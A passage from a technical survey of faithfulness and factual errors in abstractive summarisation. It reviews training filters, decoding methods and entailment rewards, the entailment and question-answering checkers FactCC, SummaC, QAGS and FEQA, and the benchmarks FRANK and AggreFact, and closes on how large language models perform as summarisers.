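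Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article. The new method averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the journalists' headlines. The workers did not rate headlines produced by loss truncation without the step that selects probable headlines, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the training. A high loss may only mean that a headline uses unusual words, so the method can discard good examples.

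A more direct filter uses an entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Roit and colleagues removed every XSum training pair whose summary the classifier judged not to follow from the article, which left 60% of the pairs. The share of generated summaries that human raters considered fully supported rose only from 27% to 31%, a difference that could be due to chance.

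The classifier was probably too lenient. The same raters judged only 24% of XSum's reference summaries to be fully supported. If the training set is similar, at most about 40% of the pairs that passed the filter had fully supported summaries, even if the filter kept every such pair.

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) describes a more precise approach. A checker identifies the unsupported words in each reference, and the training loss ignores only those words, so the model can still learn from the rest of the summary. Cao, Dong and Cheung instead penalised additions only if they were false. According to their own classifier, the share of names and numbers that were true rose from 83% to as much as 93%. Because they used the same classifier in training, this is weaker evidence than a human evaluation.

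### More faithful or just more extractive

A summariser can become more faithful by copying more of its source. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more common as summary sentences become more abstractive. A method may therefore seem to improve a model's understanding when it only makes the model copy more.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues tested for this in *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021). They divided the Gigaword training headlines into four groups by coverage, the share of a headline's words that occur in the source, and fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group, without any method for improving faithfulness. Three crowd workers then judged whether the source supported each model's headlines for 200 articles. The first four rows of the table show these control models, and the rest show models trained or selected in other ways.

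| Model | Words from the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-coverage quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Highest-coverage quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All training data | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Unsupported words ignored | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% |

The control models form a curve of the faithfulness expected at each level of copying. A straight line between the third and fourth quarters gives an expected score of 87.8% for loss truncation and 87.5% for the method that ignores unsupported words. Both methods score higher than the ordinary model but slightly below the curve, so Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying.

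The figures could also mean that simply choosing extractive training examples works as well as the more elaborate methods. Loss truncation raised the share of copied words by 3.4 points over the ordinary model, which on this part of the curve accounts for less than one point of its almost four-point gain in faithfulness. But the control models also benefit from a kind of filter, because headlines that take most of their words from the source seldom add a new fact. With only 200 articles, differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

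The selector generates a headline with each of the four control models and picks the most abstractive one that a checker classifies as faithful. Its headlines contained less copied text than the ordinary model's and scored about 2.5 points above the curve. When human judgements replaced the checker, the selected headlines were 98% faithful, with 64% of their words from the source. The models could therefore produce faithful abstractive headlines for almost every article, but the selector could not reliably identify them.

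### Checking faithfulness during decoding

Systems can also select among several summaries from a single model. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, found that a wider beam in BART contained more faithful candidates, but the most probable summary improved very little. They therefore used automatic checkers to choose the most faithful of ten candidates.

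Their second method, lookahead, checks faithfulness while the model is still writing. For each possible next word, the model quickly drafts the rest of the summary, and a checker compares the complete draft with the source. The score for the word is

score = log P(summary so far | x) + w × h(completed draft, x)

where x is the source, h is the checker's score and w sets its weight. A word that seems likely now but leads to an unsupported statement later can therefore lose to a less likely word.

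Crowd workers judged 200 XSum summaries for each method:

| Decoding method | No factual error | Major factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from probable words | 32.0% | 55.0% |
| Greedy decoding | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| Beam search with selection | 49.5% | 36.5% |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 31.5% |

The workers also considered the lookahead summaries the most informative. On CNN/Daily Mail, they found no errors in 98% of the beam-search summaries, which left almost no room for improvement. That result is far better than the 25% error rate for BART in Wu and colleagues' figures. The difference shows how much such rates depend on the judges and their instructions.

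The checker in lookahead measures how similar the summary is to the source, so copying can raise the score. Wan and colleagues found that abstractiveness fell by 7% compared with beam search, while the share of error-free summaries rose by 30%. Copying may explain part of the gain, but they did not compare lookahead with control models at the same level of copying. Lookahead is also slow, taking 3 seconds per summary compared with 0.39 for greedy decoding. Training a second BART model on the lookahead summaries cut the time to 0.49 seconds and preserved a little over half of the improvement as measured by one automatic checker.

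### Rewarding entailment

Roit and colleagues built the check into training through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own output and receives a reward for it. They started with T5, a pretrained model with 11 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on XSum. The model then wrote new summaries, and the entailment classifier scored each one against the article. The reward for each word was

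reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailment) + α × log(P_old / P_new)

The first term applies only at the end of the summary. The second compares the word's probability before and after the new training, and discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. Without this second term, the model could get a high reward for vague or copied sentences. This stage uses no reference summaries, so their unsupported details no longer affect the model directly.

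Raters judged summaries of 100 articles. The last column shows how often the classifier accepted the summaries on the full test set.

| Summaries | Understandable | Fully supported, human raters | Supported, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 99.3% | 23.6% | Not reported |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.0% | 27.3% | 63.9% |
| Fine-tuning on filtered data | 96.3% | 31.3% | 74.5% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 98.0% | 39.0% | 83.2% |
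| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 98.7% | 56.6% | 94.7% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, almost every summary was easy to understand, but only slightly more than a quarter were fully supported. The entailment reward doubled that share but lowered ROUGE-1 from 45.3 to 41.8, which is unsurprising when most of the reference summaries are unfaithful themselves.

The model became more faithful partly by writing shorter, less specific summaries. With the weaker restraint (α = 0.1), the average summary shrank from 22 words to 18, and the share of words from the source rose from 69% to 75%. Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict had changed during training with α = 0.2. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a time or place, and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one, such as "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth".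 Raters still found that the shorter summaries covered the main points better. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, wrote summaries that were too short, at half the length of the references.

Raters found that more than 40% of even the best version's summaries lacked full support, while the classifier accepted almost 95%. Of the 39 summaries that a majority of raters rejected, 28 contained small additions such as names, numbers and job titles, and the classifier had accepted most of these. Roit and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have used information learned in training, and so treated a true but unsupported title such as O'Malley's as following from the article. Reinforcement learning could not correct these errors because summaries containing them already received a high reward.

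## Automatic checks by entailment and question answering, 2019–2022

Because ROUGE does not use the source text, from 2019 researchers developed checkers that compare a summary with its source. Entailment checkers estimate how likely each summary sentence is to follow from the source. Question-answering checkers generate questions from the summary and test whether the source gives the same answers. In their designers' own tests, these methods usually agreed with human judgements better than earlier methods. Several did much worse when other teams tested them, especially on summaries by newer models.

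### Reranking summaries by entailment

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Researchers train these models on large collections of labelled sentence pairs, such as SNLI and MultiNLI. In a summary check, a sentence passes only if the source entails it.

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested whether entailment models could pick out faithful summaries. Like the selection method that Wan and colleagues later used, theirs scored the candidates from beam search and chose the best-supported one. For a summary with sentences s₁ to sₙ, the score was

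score = (1/n) Σⱼ max N(d, sⱼ)

where N(d, sⱼ) is the probability that source sentence d entails summary sentence sⱼ, and the maximum is over all sentences in the source. The formula takes the maximum because one source sentence can be enough to support a summary sentence. It then takes the average because every summary sentence needs support.

The team first had nine crowd workers check each system's summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The pointer-generator with coverage made errors in 8% of its summaries, Bottom-Up in 25%, and Chen and Bansal's system in 26%. One article reported that Prince George might soon become an older brother because the duchess was due to give birth. A summary of it contained the sentence "prince george is due to give birth to her second child".

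For the reranking experiment, Falke and colleagues used Chen and Bansal's system and five entailment models. They chose 107 articles for which a sample of five candidate summaries included at least one correct and one incorrect summary, so a perfect ranking would always put a correct one first. The system's own ranking put an incorrect summary first for 42% of these articles. Two entailment models increased that share, and two reduced it slightly. ESIM, one of the two that reduced it, replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one for 23 articles but did the reverse for 20. Only BERT made a clear difference, reducing the share to 28%.

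The team then used ESIM to rerank 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 new articles, because the BERT version was not available for this final test. The number of incorrect summaries rose from 26 to 29. The increase is small and could be due to chance, so it does not show that reranking does harm, but ESIM clearly brought no large benefit. Barrantes, Herudek and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, repeated the ranking task with Transformers trained on harder entailment examples and found them significantly more accurate.

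### Why shared words mislead entailment models

In a simpler test, Falke and colleagues gave five entailment models 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. ESIM, the most accurate of the five, failed to prefer the correct sentence in 32% of cases. BERT failed in 36%, and human judges in 16%.

One source sentence reports that a home "which was built for" the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary sentence, "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing", uses only words from the source, in their original order. All five models gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%, and four of them scored it higher than the correct alternative.

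McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suggested that entailment models rely on shortcuts that work for common examples but fail on harder ones. A model with the lexical overlap shortcut accepts any sentence whose words all occur in the source, such as "Iran warned the White House" from "the White House warned Iran". With the subsequence shortcut, a model accepts any unbroken stretch of the source, such as "the envoy resigned" from "the minister who met the envoy resigned". With the constituent shortcut, it accepts any complete grammatical unit of the source, such as "the talks fail" from "if the talks fail, Iran will withdraw".

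McCoy and colleagues built a test set with many examples where these shortcuts give the wrong answer. Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, performed very poorly on it. This is a serious weakness for checking summaries, because a model that relies on shared words is likely to accept a summary that swaps who did what to whom.

Shared words do not explain every failure. Falke and colleagues also pointed out that the entailment models had been trained on texts unlike news articles. *FEQA* gives an example in which the source and summary share few words. The source reports that staff at a hospital in Wrexham were under "considerable pressure", while the summary claims that inspectors had rated a ward "inadequate" and found patients at risk of harm. An entailment model gave this invented summary a score of 73%.

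### Training on artificial errors

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a checker, FactCC, on errors like those that summarisers make. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so a program created the training examples from CNN/Daily Mail articles. It took single sentences from an article and treated them as claims about that article. Unchanged sentences counted as consistent, as did paraphrases that the program made by translating a sentence into another language and back. To create inconsistent claims, it made four kinds of change:

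| Change | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |
| Name | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
| Number | $12.6million lien | $3.45million lien |
| Pronoun | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |

The program also duplicated or deleted random words, to prepare the checker for clumsy output. It produced about a million examples, half of them inconsistent. The team then fine-tuned BERT to classify a claim as consistent or inconsistent with an article.

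They labelled 503 sentences from real summarisers and tested FactCC on them. Its balanced accuracy was 74%. This is the average of the share of consistent sentences that the checker accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects, so a checker that always gives the same answer scores 50%, even if most of the sentences are consistent. BERT models trained on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking collection, scored only about 52%.

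That comparison may exaggerate the advantage of artificial errors. Kryściński and colleagues removed the neutral examples from MultiNLI and FEVER before training, so the training data included contradictions but no merely unsupported claims, which are common in summaries.

FactCC's training data also had gaps. The name change replaces a name in the claim with another from the article, but it does not swap the subject and object. It could turn "the White House warned Iran" into "the White House warned France", but not into "Iran warned the White House". The checker may still learn to recognise some wrong roles. In one article, publicist Angela Moore says the musician B.B. King is back home with his grandchildren. The summary read "Angela Moore was back home resting", and a version of FactCC that highlights suspicious words correctly flagged the sentence.

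Most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to create with programmed changes to text. Because it checks one summary sentence at a time, it also misses errors that depend on several sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

### Scoring sentence by sentence

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) argued in *SummaC* that earlier attempts had failed because entailment models were trained on single sentences but had to judge whole articles. In their example, the source supports the first two sentences of a summary but not the third. An entailment model given the whole article and summary produced a probability of entailment of 0.91. When the same model compared individual sentences, the best matches for the three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which correctly identified the third as unsupported.

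SummaC arranges these comparisons in a matrix with a row for each source sentence and a column for each summary sentence. The table shows an invented example:

| Source sentence | Summary: "The council rejected a plan to close the library." | Summary: "The mayor will resign." |
|---|---|---|
| Riverton council on Monday rejected the mayor's plan to close the town library. | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| The mayor said the vote had disappointed her. | 0.04 | 0.08 |
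| The library opened in 1921. | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **Best match** | **0.95** | **0.08** |

The summary's score is the average of the best matches, (0.95 + 0.08)/2 = 0.515. Without the invented resignation, the score would be 0.95. The researchers choose a threshold and reject any summary that scores below it.

Averaging makes a single false sentence harder to detect in a longer summary. If the summary above had three more sentences, each with a best match of 0.95, its score would rise to 0.776, although the false claim would remain. The method can also reject a faithful sentence that combines facts from two source sentences, because neither entails it alone.

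Falke and colleagues had used the same scoring rule, so the rule does not explain the better results. Laban and colleagues tested it on six collections of human judgements. Average balanced accuracy was 57% with a 2016 entailment model of a type that Falke and colleagues had also used, and 72% with a large Transformer trained on MultiNLI and a newer dataset, VitaminC.

Splitting the text into sentences helped some models much more than others. It raised the balanced accuracy of a model trained only on MultiNLI from 56% to 70%. The model also trained on VitaminC scored 72% with or without splitting. Training on better data therefore removed much of the difficulty with long inputs.

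A second version of SummaC uses all the scores in a column instead of only the best match. It sorts them into 50 narrow bands, counts how many fall into each, and converts the counts into a single score using weights learned from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. This makes the result less dependent on a single high score that may be wrong, and it raised balanced accuracy from 72% to 74%.

VitaminC should make it harder for a model to rely on shared words, because it pairs each claim with one sentence that supports it and another that does not. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* presents InFusE, a checker that still had this weakness although its model was trained on both MultiNLI and VitaminC. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) examined a sample of the unfaithful sentences that InFusE had scored close to 1. Most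 overlapped heavily with the source and differed from it only in a few words or in word order.

### Checking by questions and answers

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced a checker called QAGS. It selects ten names and noun phrases from the summary as possible answers, and a BART model generates questions to fit them. QAGS removes duplicates and other poor questions, then keeps the 20 most probable. A BERT model answers each question from the summary and again from the source. QAGS measures the word overlap between the two answers with the F1 score and averages the results.

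Take a shortened version of the reversed headline from 2015, "Iran warns of new sanctions". The source sentence reports that the White House warned Iran of possible new sanctions. Two questions might produce these answers:

| Question | Answer from the headline | Answer from the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns of new sanctions? | Iran | the White House | 0 |
| What does Iran warn of? | new sanctions | possible new sanctions | 0.8 |

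The first question reveals the reversal, and the headline's score is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. The second question assumes that Iran gave a warning, so the correct result is that the source has no answer. A model that only looks for words near "Iran" and "warn" may return the sanctions instead. If QAGS had generated only the second question, the headline would have scored 0.8.

One real summary said that the rugby league player Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season. For the question "Who scored their first try of the season?", QAGS got the answer "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article. Comparing such answers shows which part of a summary is wrong, which an entailment score alone does not.

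*FEQA* works similarly, but it hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence, generates a question about it, and uses the hidden phrase as the expected answer instead of answering the question from the summary. One article names Ross Wallace and Steven Reid as footballers who could return for a match, but the summary replaces Wallace with Dean Marney. The question about Marney's name produced the answer "Ross Wallace" from the article, which exposed the error.

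In their designers' tests, both methods agreed with human judges better than the alternatives did. QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 0.29 for ROUGE-1, but only 0.17 on XSum, compared with 0.13 for ROUGE-1. In a separate study, FEQA had correlations of 0.32 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.26 on XSum, while an entailment model had correlations close to zero. On the 373 sentence pairs from the 2019 study, QAGS chose correctly 72% of the time and FactCC 70%, a difference of about eight pairs.

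### Errors that the questions miss

A question-answering checker can detect an error only if one of its questions depends on the altered word. QAGS and FEQA take their answers from names and noun phrases, so no question has a verb or a negation as its answer. Suppose a council rejected the mayor's plan to close a library, but the summary reads "Council approves mayor's plan to close library". The questions might be "Who approves the mayor's plan?" and "What does the council approve?" A model that overlooks the difference between "approves" and "rejected" will answer "the council" and "the mayor's plan" from both the source and the summary, so the reversed summary gets a perfect score.

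Lost negations cause the same difficulty. If the source says snow was not predicted and the summary says it was, the answering model may answer "What was predicted?" with "snow" for both texts. The checker catches the error only if the model finds no answer in the source.

Generating more questions helps to some extent. On CNN/Daily Mail, the correlation between QAGS and human judgements was 0.42 with five questions, 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50. But extra questions about the council and the plan would still not check the verb. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing more varied answers so that QAGS can detect a wider range of errors.

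Question-answering checkers also flag errors that aren't there. Wang and colleagues examined 400 questions about XSum summaries and found that the answering model got 32.5% wrong when it used the article, but only 1.75% when it used the summary, which is a single sentence and much simpler than the article. In another 8% of cases, both answers were correct but used different words. When asked where researchers had found some mummified birds, the model gave "ancient Egypt" as one answer and "six separate catacombs" as the other. QAGS treated these as a conflict because they share no words.

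### Seven categories of error

The designers had tested their checkers on different summaries with different human judges, so their results were hard to compare. In 2021, Pagnoni and colleagues created a common test, FRANK, from 2,250 summaries by nine systems. Their annotators assigned each error to one of seven categories. In the source text for the examples below, the American drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak.

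| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The verb or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Entity | A main participant or its description | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine |
| Circumstance | A time, place or similar detail | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | A pronoun with a wrong or missing referent | "They" with no earlier mention of the scientists |
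| Discourse link | The order or logical connection of statements | Human trials come before DNA sequencing |
| Out of article | Information missing from the source | China has started clinical trials |
| Grammar | A sentence too garbled to understand | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

FRANK's categories do not separate reversed meaning from other errors. Swapped roles count as entity errors, along with wrong names, while an opposite verb or a lost negation counts as a predicate error. FRANK therefore does not show how often summaries reverse the meaning of their source.

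The next table gives the share of each system's summaries with any error, followed by the share of faulty summaries in each category. A summary can contain several kinds of error, so some rows add up to more than 100%.

| System | Any error | Predicate | Entity | Circumstance | Coreference | Link | Out of article | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/Daily Mail** | | | | | | | | |
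| Attention model | 74.8% | 11% | 46% | 13% | 15% | 5% | 14% | 24% |
| Pointer-generator | 26.5% | 4% | 46% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| Bottom-Up | 62.6% | 6% | 56% | 6% | 17% | 9% | 6% | 21% |
| Liu and Lapata's model | 27.2% | 10% | 37% | 10% | 23% | 3% | 13% | 10% |
| BART | 23.8% | 4% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 4% | 17% | 17% |
| **XSum** | | | | | | | | |
| Pointer-generator | 96.9% | 16% | 28% | 11% | 1% | 1% | 34% | 13% |
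| Convolutional network | 89.8% | 10% | 24% | 18% | 1% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Transformer from scratch | 96.9% | 10% | 32% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| Transformer with BERT | 83.7% | 10% | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |

The running text of the FRANK paper swaps the totals for BART and for Liu and Lapata's model. It lists Liu and Lapata's model at 23%, but the detailed results list it at 27%.

Entity errors were the most common type on CNN/Daily Mail for every system except BART, which had more coreference errors. On XSum, information from outside the article was the most common problem. XSum summaries are only one sentence long, so there is almost no room for errors that span several sentences.

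Annotators agreed more on whether a sentence contained an error than on the kind of error. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 among the three annotators for whether a sentence contained an error. It was 0.39 for the category of error when all three had found one. The majority's decision matched an expert's much more closely, with a kappa of 0.86, although this comparison covered only 201 judgements.

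Annotators often overlooked pronouns with no referent in the summary. When two annotators marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third had found no error in about 70% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that after reading the article, people fill in the missing name without noticing.

### Which checkers caught which errors

A checker can seem accurate merely because it gives lower scores to XSum summaries, which contain more errors than those from CNN/Daily Mail, even if it cannot find the bad summaries within either dataset. To correct for this, Pagnoni and colleagues removed the average differences between systems and datasets before calculating the correlation with human judgements. They also tested DAE, an entailment checker that judges each grammatical link in a sentence separately, and BERTScore, which compares the BERT vectors of words in the summary and the source.

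| Method | Both datasets | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| DAE | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

FactCC and BERTScore were clearly better than ROUGE on CNN/Daily Mail, but FactCC was no better on XSum. The two question-answering checkers, FEQA and QAGS, did far worse than in their designers' tests. FEQA's original test had combined sentences from several systems, so differences between those systems may have raised its correlation. QAGS's designers had used one summariser per dataset, so this cannot explain its drop. QAGS generated ten questions per summary for FRANK instead of 20, which may explain part of the drop. DAE was also at a disadvantage because its input limit cut off the ends of long articles.

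To find out which errors each method detected, the researchers left out one broad group of errors at a time and measured how much the correlation with human judgements fell. FactCC was the best at detecting wrong predicates, entities and circumstances, which fits its training on negations and changed names. It was almost useless for coreference and discourse link errors, which DAE detected best. QAGS also responded mainly to wrong predicates, entities and circumstances, but FEQA's scores for these errors tended to correlate negatively with human judgements. Both question-answering checkers had negative correlations for errors involving several sentences.

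BERTScore had the highest overall correlation with human judgements, but mostly because it detected garbled sentences and information from outside the article. It was weak at detecting wrong predicates and entities, so it was a poor choice for detecting reversed meaning. ROUGE-L correlated negatively with human judgements of wrong predicates, entities and circumstances.

FactCC, DAE and QAGS all did worse on CNN/Daily Mail summaries by pretrained models than on those by older systems. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that FactCC's artificial errors are more like the older systems' mistakes.

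### Accuracy on newer summarisers

In the benchmark by Laban and colleagues, the better version of SummaC had a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 69% for QuestEval, which generates questions from both the summary and the source. FactCC scored 63% and FEQA 59%. SummaC was also faster, processing about 430 articles a minute, while the question-answering checkers processed 20 to 40. But like many tests of such checkers, the benchmark relied on old summaries, many of them by systems such as the pointer-generator, whose errors are often easy to spot.

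Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine collections of human judgements into one benchmark, AggreFact, and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that produced them. The oldest summaries came from systems that predate the Transformer, and the newest from BART, PEGASUS and T5. The table gives balanced accuracy with a separate threshold for each collection and group. QAFactEval is a later question-answering checker.

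| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail, oldest | CNN/Daily Mail, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 69.7% | 59.4% | Not tested | 73.1% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 63.7% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| SummaC, best match | 76.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 56.1% |
| SummaC, all matches | 78.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 65.9% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, the five checkers' scores were about ten percentage points lower on average for the newest summaries than for the oldest. QAFactEval fell from first place to fourth. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to subtler errors, since older systems made obvious ones such as repetition. On XSum, three of the four checkers tested on both the oldest and newest summaries did slightly better on the newest. DAE scored highest on the newest XSum summaries, but the version tested had been trained on human labels for older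 XSum summaries, which is also why the researchers did not test it on those.

No checker was always best, and the ranking depended on how the researchers set the threshold. When each checker used a single threshold for all the newest summaries, QuestEval came first on CNN/Daily Mail with 70%, and SummaC's better version fell from first to last with 61%. QuestEval's lead over the other four was not statistically significant. On XSum, DAE scored 70%, significantly better than all the others, while QuestEval scored 60%. Scores are generally lower for abstractive summaries, even faithful ones, so a threshold that suits one dataset can be wrong for another.

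The results also varied by type of error. The researchers measured recall, the share of faulty summaries that a checker rejects, on summaries that contained only one type of error. The table covers only intrinsic errors. About nine in ten of the summaries in this test came from older systems.

| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail, noun phrase | CNN/Daily Mail, predicate | XSum, noun phrase | XSum, predicate |
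|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 62.8% | 50.0% | 33.2% | 44.2% |
| QAFactEval | 56.3% | 51.7% | 66.8% | 75.2% |
| SummaC, best match | 66.1% | 71.7% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| SummaC, all matches | 62.8% | 65.0% | 54.1% | 62.8% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, the two question-answering checkers missed about half of the wrong predicates, while the two versions of SummaC missed about a third. This fits the expectation that questions about names and nouns will miss altered verbs, although these results cover only 60 summaries. On XSum, however, QAFactEval detected more wrong predicates than either version of SummaC. Part of the difference may come from stricter thresholds, since recall doesn't count false alarms and a checker that rejected every summary would score 100%.

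The human judgements behind these comparisons are not fully reliable either. While removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that annotators had labelled faithful in one collection and unfaithful in another. Two collections also differed on which errors BART tends to make on XSum, with more intrinsic errors in one and more invented names and noun phrases in the other.

Nearly all this evidence comes from short news articles. Zhang and colleagues later tested InFusE on longer and more varied texts. Because a summary sentence may combine several facts, InFusE adds source sentences one at a time, starting with the most relevant, until another sentence no longer makes the result clearer. The researchers measured the probability that InFusE scores a faithful summary higher than an unfaithful one, which would be 50% by guessing. It was 76% on CNN/Daily Mail and 73% on XSum, but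 only 54% on chemistry papers, 53% on groups of news articles and 52% on meeting transcripts.

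## Errors of large language models as summarisers, 2022–2026

From 2022, general-purpose language models began to replace summarisers trained on a single news dataset. On short news articles, readers preferred the general models' summaries and rarely complained of false statements. On clinical notes, research papers and long technical documents, however, researchers still found lost negations, broadened claims and unsupported additions, and newer models did not always make fewer of these errors.

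### Summarising on instruction

BART and PEGASUS learned each style of summary from a large set of reference summaries. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt the task from a prompt such as "Summarize the article in three sentences". But it had only learned to continue ordinary text, so it did not always treat the prompt as a request. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak et al., 2023) reproduces its summary of an article about a £140,000 handbag. GPT-3 called the bag the most expensive in the world, which contradicts the article, and then added the question "What is the main idea of the article?", as a school exercise might.

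Instruction tuning largely corrects this habit. Developers train the model further on many tasks worded as instructions, using example answers or reinforcement learning. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models on 100 articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Three crowd workers marked each summary as faithful or unfaithful. The table gives the average score for some of the systems, where 1 means every worker marked every summary faithful. The sizes of the instruction-tuned models are estimates. BRIO is a fine-tuned summariser that had the best published ROUGE scores on both datasets.

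| Summaries by | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Instruction-tuned, 350 million | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Instruction-tuned, 6.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Instruction-tuned, 175 billion | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| The same model, shown five reference summaries | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Journalists (reference summaries) | 0.84 | 0.37 |

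The smallest instruction-tuned model matched or beat the original GPT-3, which was 500 times as large. Zhang's team concluded that instruction tuning, not size, was the key to summarising from a prompt alone. Among the instruction-tuned models, however, faithfulness on XSum rose with size, from 0.81 to 0.97. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) found the same pattern in a newer family of models, Qwen2.5, whose faithfulness score rose from 0.72 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.95 at 7 billion.

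The fifth row of the table comes close to a controlled experiment on the effect of XSum's unsupported reference summaries. The researchers put five articles and their reference summaries in the best model's prompt, before the article to be summarised. The model's faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77, although its parameters had not changed. The five examples made it more likely to add unsupported details, a tendency that PEGASUS had learned more strongly from the whole training set.

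Some of the improvement may come from copying. Zhang's team hired freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles and found that the best model paraphrased much less than the writers did. Readers rated the two sets of summaries about equally overall, but individual readers had stable preferences for one or the other.

### Readers and automatic scores disagree

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, asked readers which summaries they would like to see while browsing the web. The study used 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from 2022, because an instruction-tuned GPT-3 might have been trained on the older test articles. For each article, three people compared summaries by GPT-3, BRIO and T0, an instruction-tuned model whose training had included both standard datasets. Each person could choose more than one summary as the best.

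| Majority's choice as best | GPT-3 | BRIO | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 58% | 36% | 8% |
| BBC | 57% | 20% | 30% |

ROUGE and readers ranked the systems differently. On XSum, GPT-3 had a ROUGE-1 score of 28.8 and BRIO had 49.7, but readers preferred GPT-3's summaries of similar BBC articles. Earlier studies had suggested that a gap of five points or more would match readers' preferences. The 21-point gap here mostly reflects that BRIO had learned to imitate the XSum references and GPT-3 had not.

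Automatic checkers had similar trouble. On CNN articles, GPT-3 averaged 0.67 on DAE and PEGASUS averaged 0.82, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found a factual error when they read GPT-3's summaries. On XSum, GPT-3 scored higher, with 0.64 to PEGASUS's 0.36. The team noticed that automatic scores tended to fall as summaries became more abstractive. GPT-3 used more new words than BRIO on CNN articles (16% compared with 12%) but fewer on BBC articles (16% compared with 25%).

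Preference is a loose measure of faithfulness, since readers may choose a summary for its length or style. For BBC articles, though, readers often cited misleading or incorrect information as their reason for rejecting BRIO's summaries. The three readers unanimously chose GPT-3's summary as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles.

GPT-3 still made semantic errors, and a few appear in the paper's examples. Goyal's team printed three summaries of a CNN article about racism at Ukraine's border to show that the model kept to a requested length. In the one- and three-sentence summaries, the three African members of the UN Security Council condemn the reports of discrimination, but in the two-sentence summary the Council itself does. If the other two are right, this is a serious case of meaning drift, because a statement by three members does not commit the Council.

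Another article was about the classified documents at Donald Trump's home. When asked who was a defendant or under investigation, GPT-3 listed Trump, the FBI, the Department of Justice and Sandy Berger. The FBI and the Department of Justice were conducting the investigation, so the answer reversed their role, much as the 2015 headlines did with Iran and the White House. The team marked this answer as wrong.

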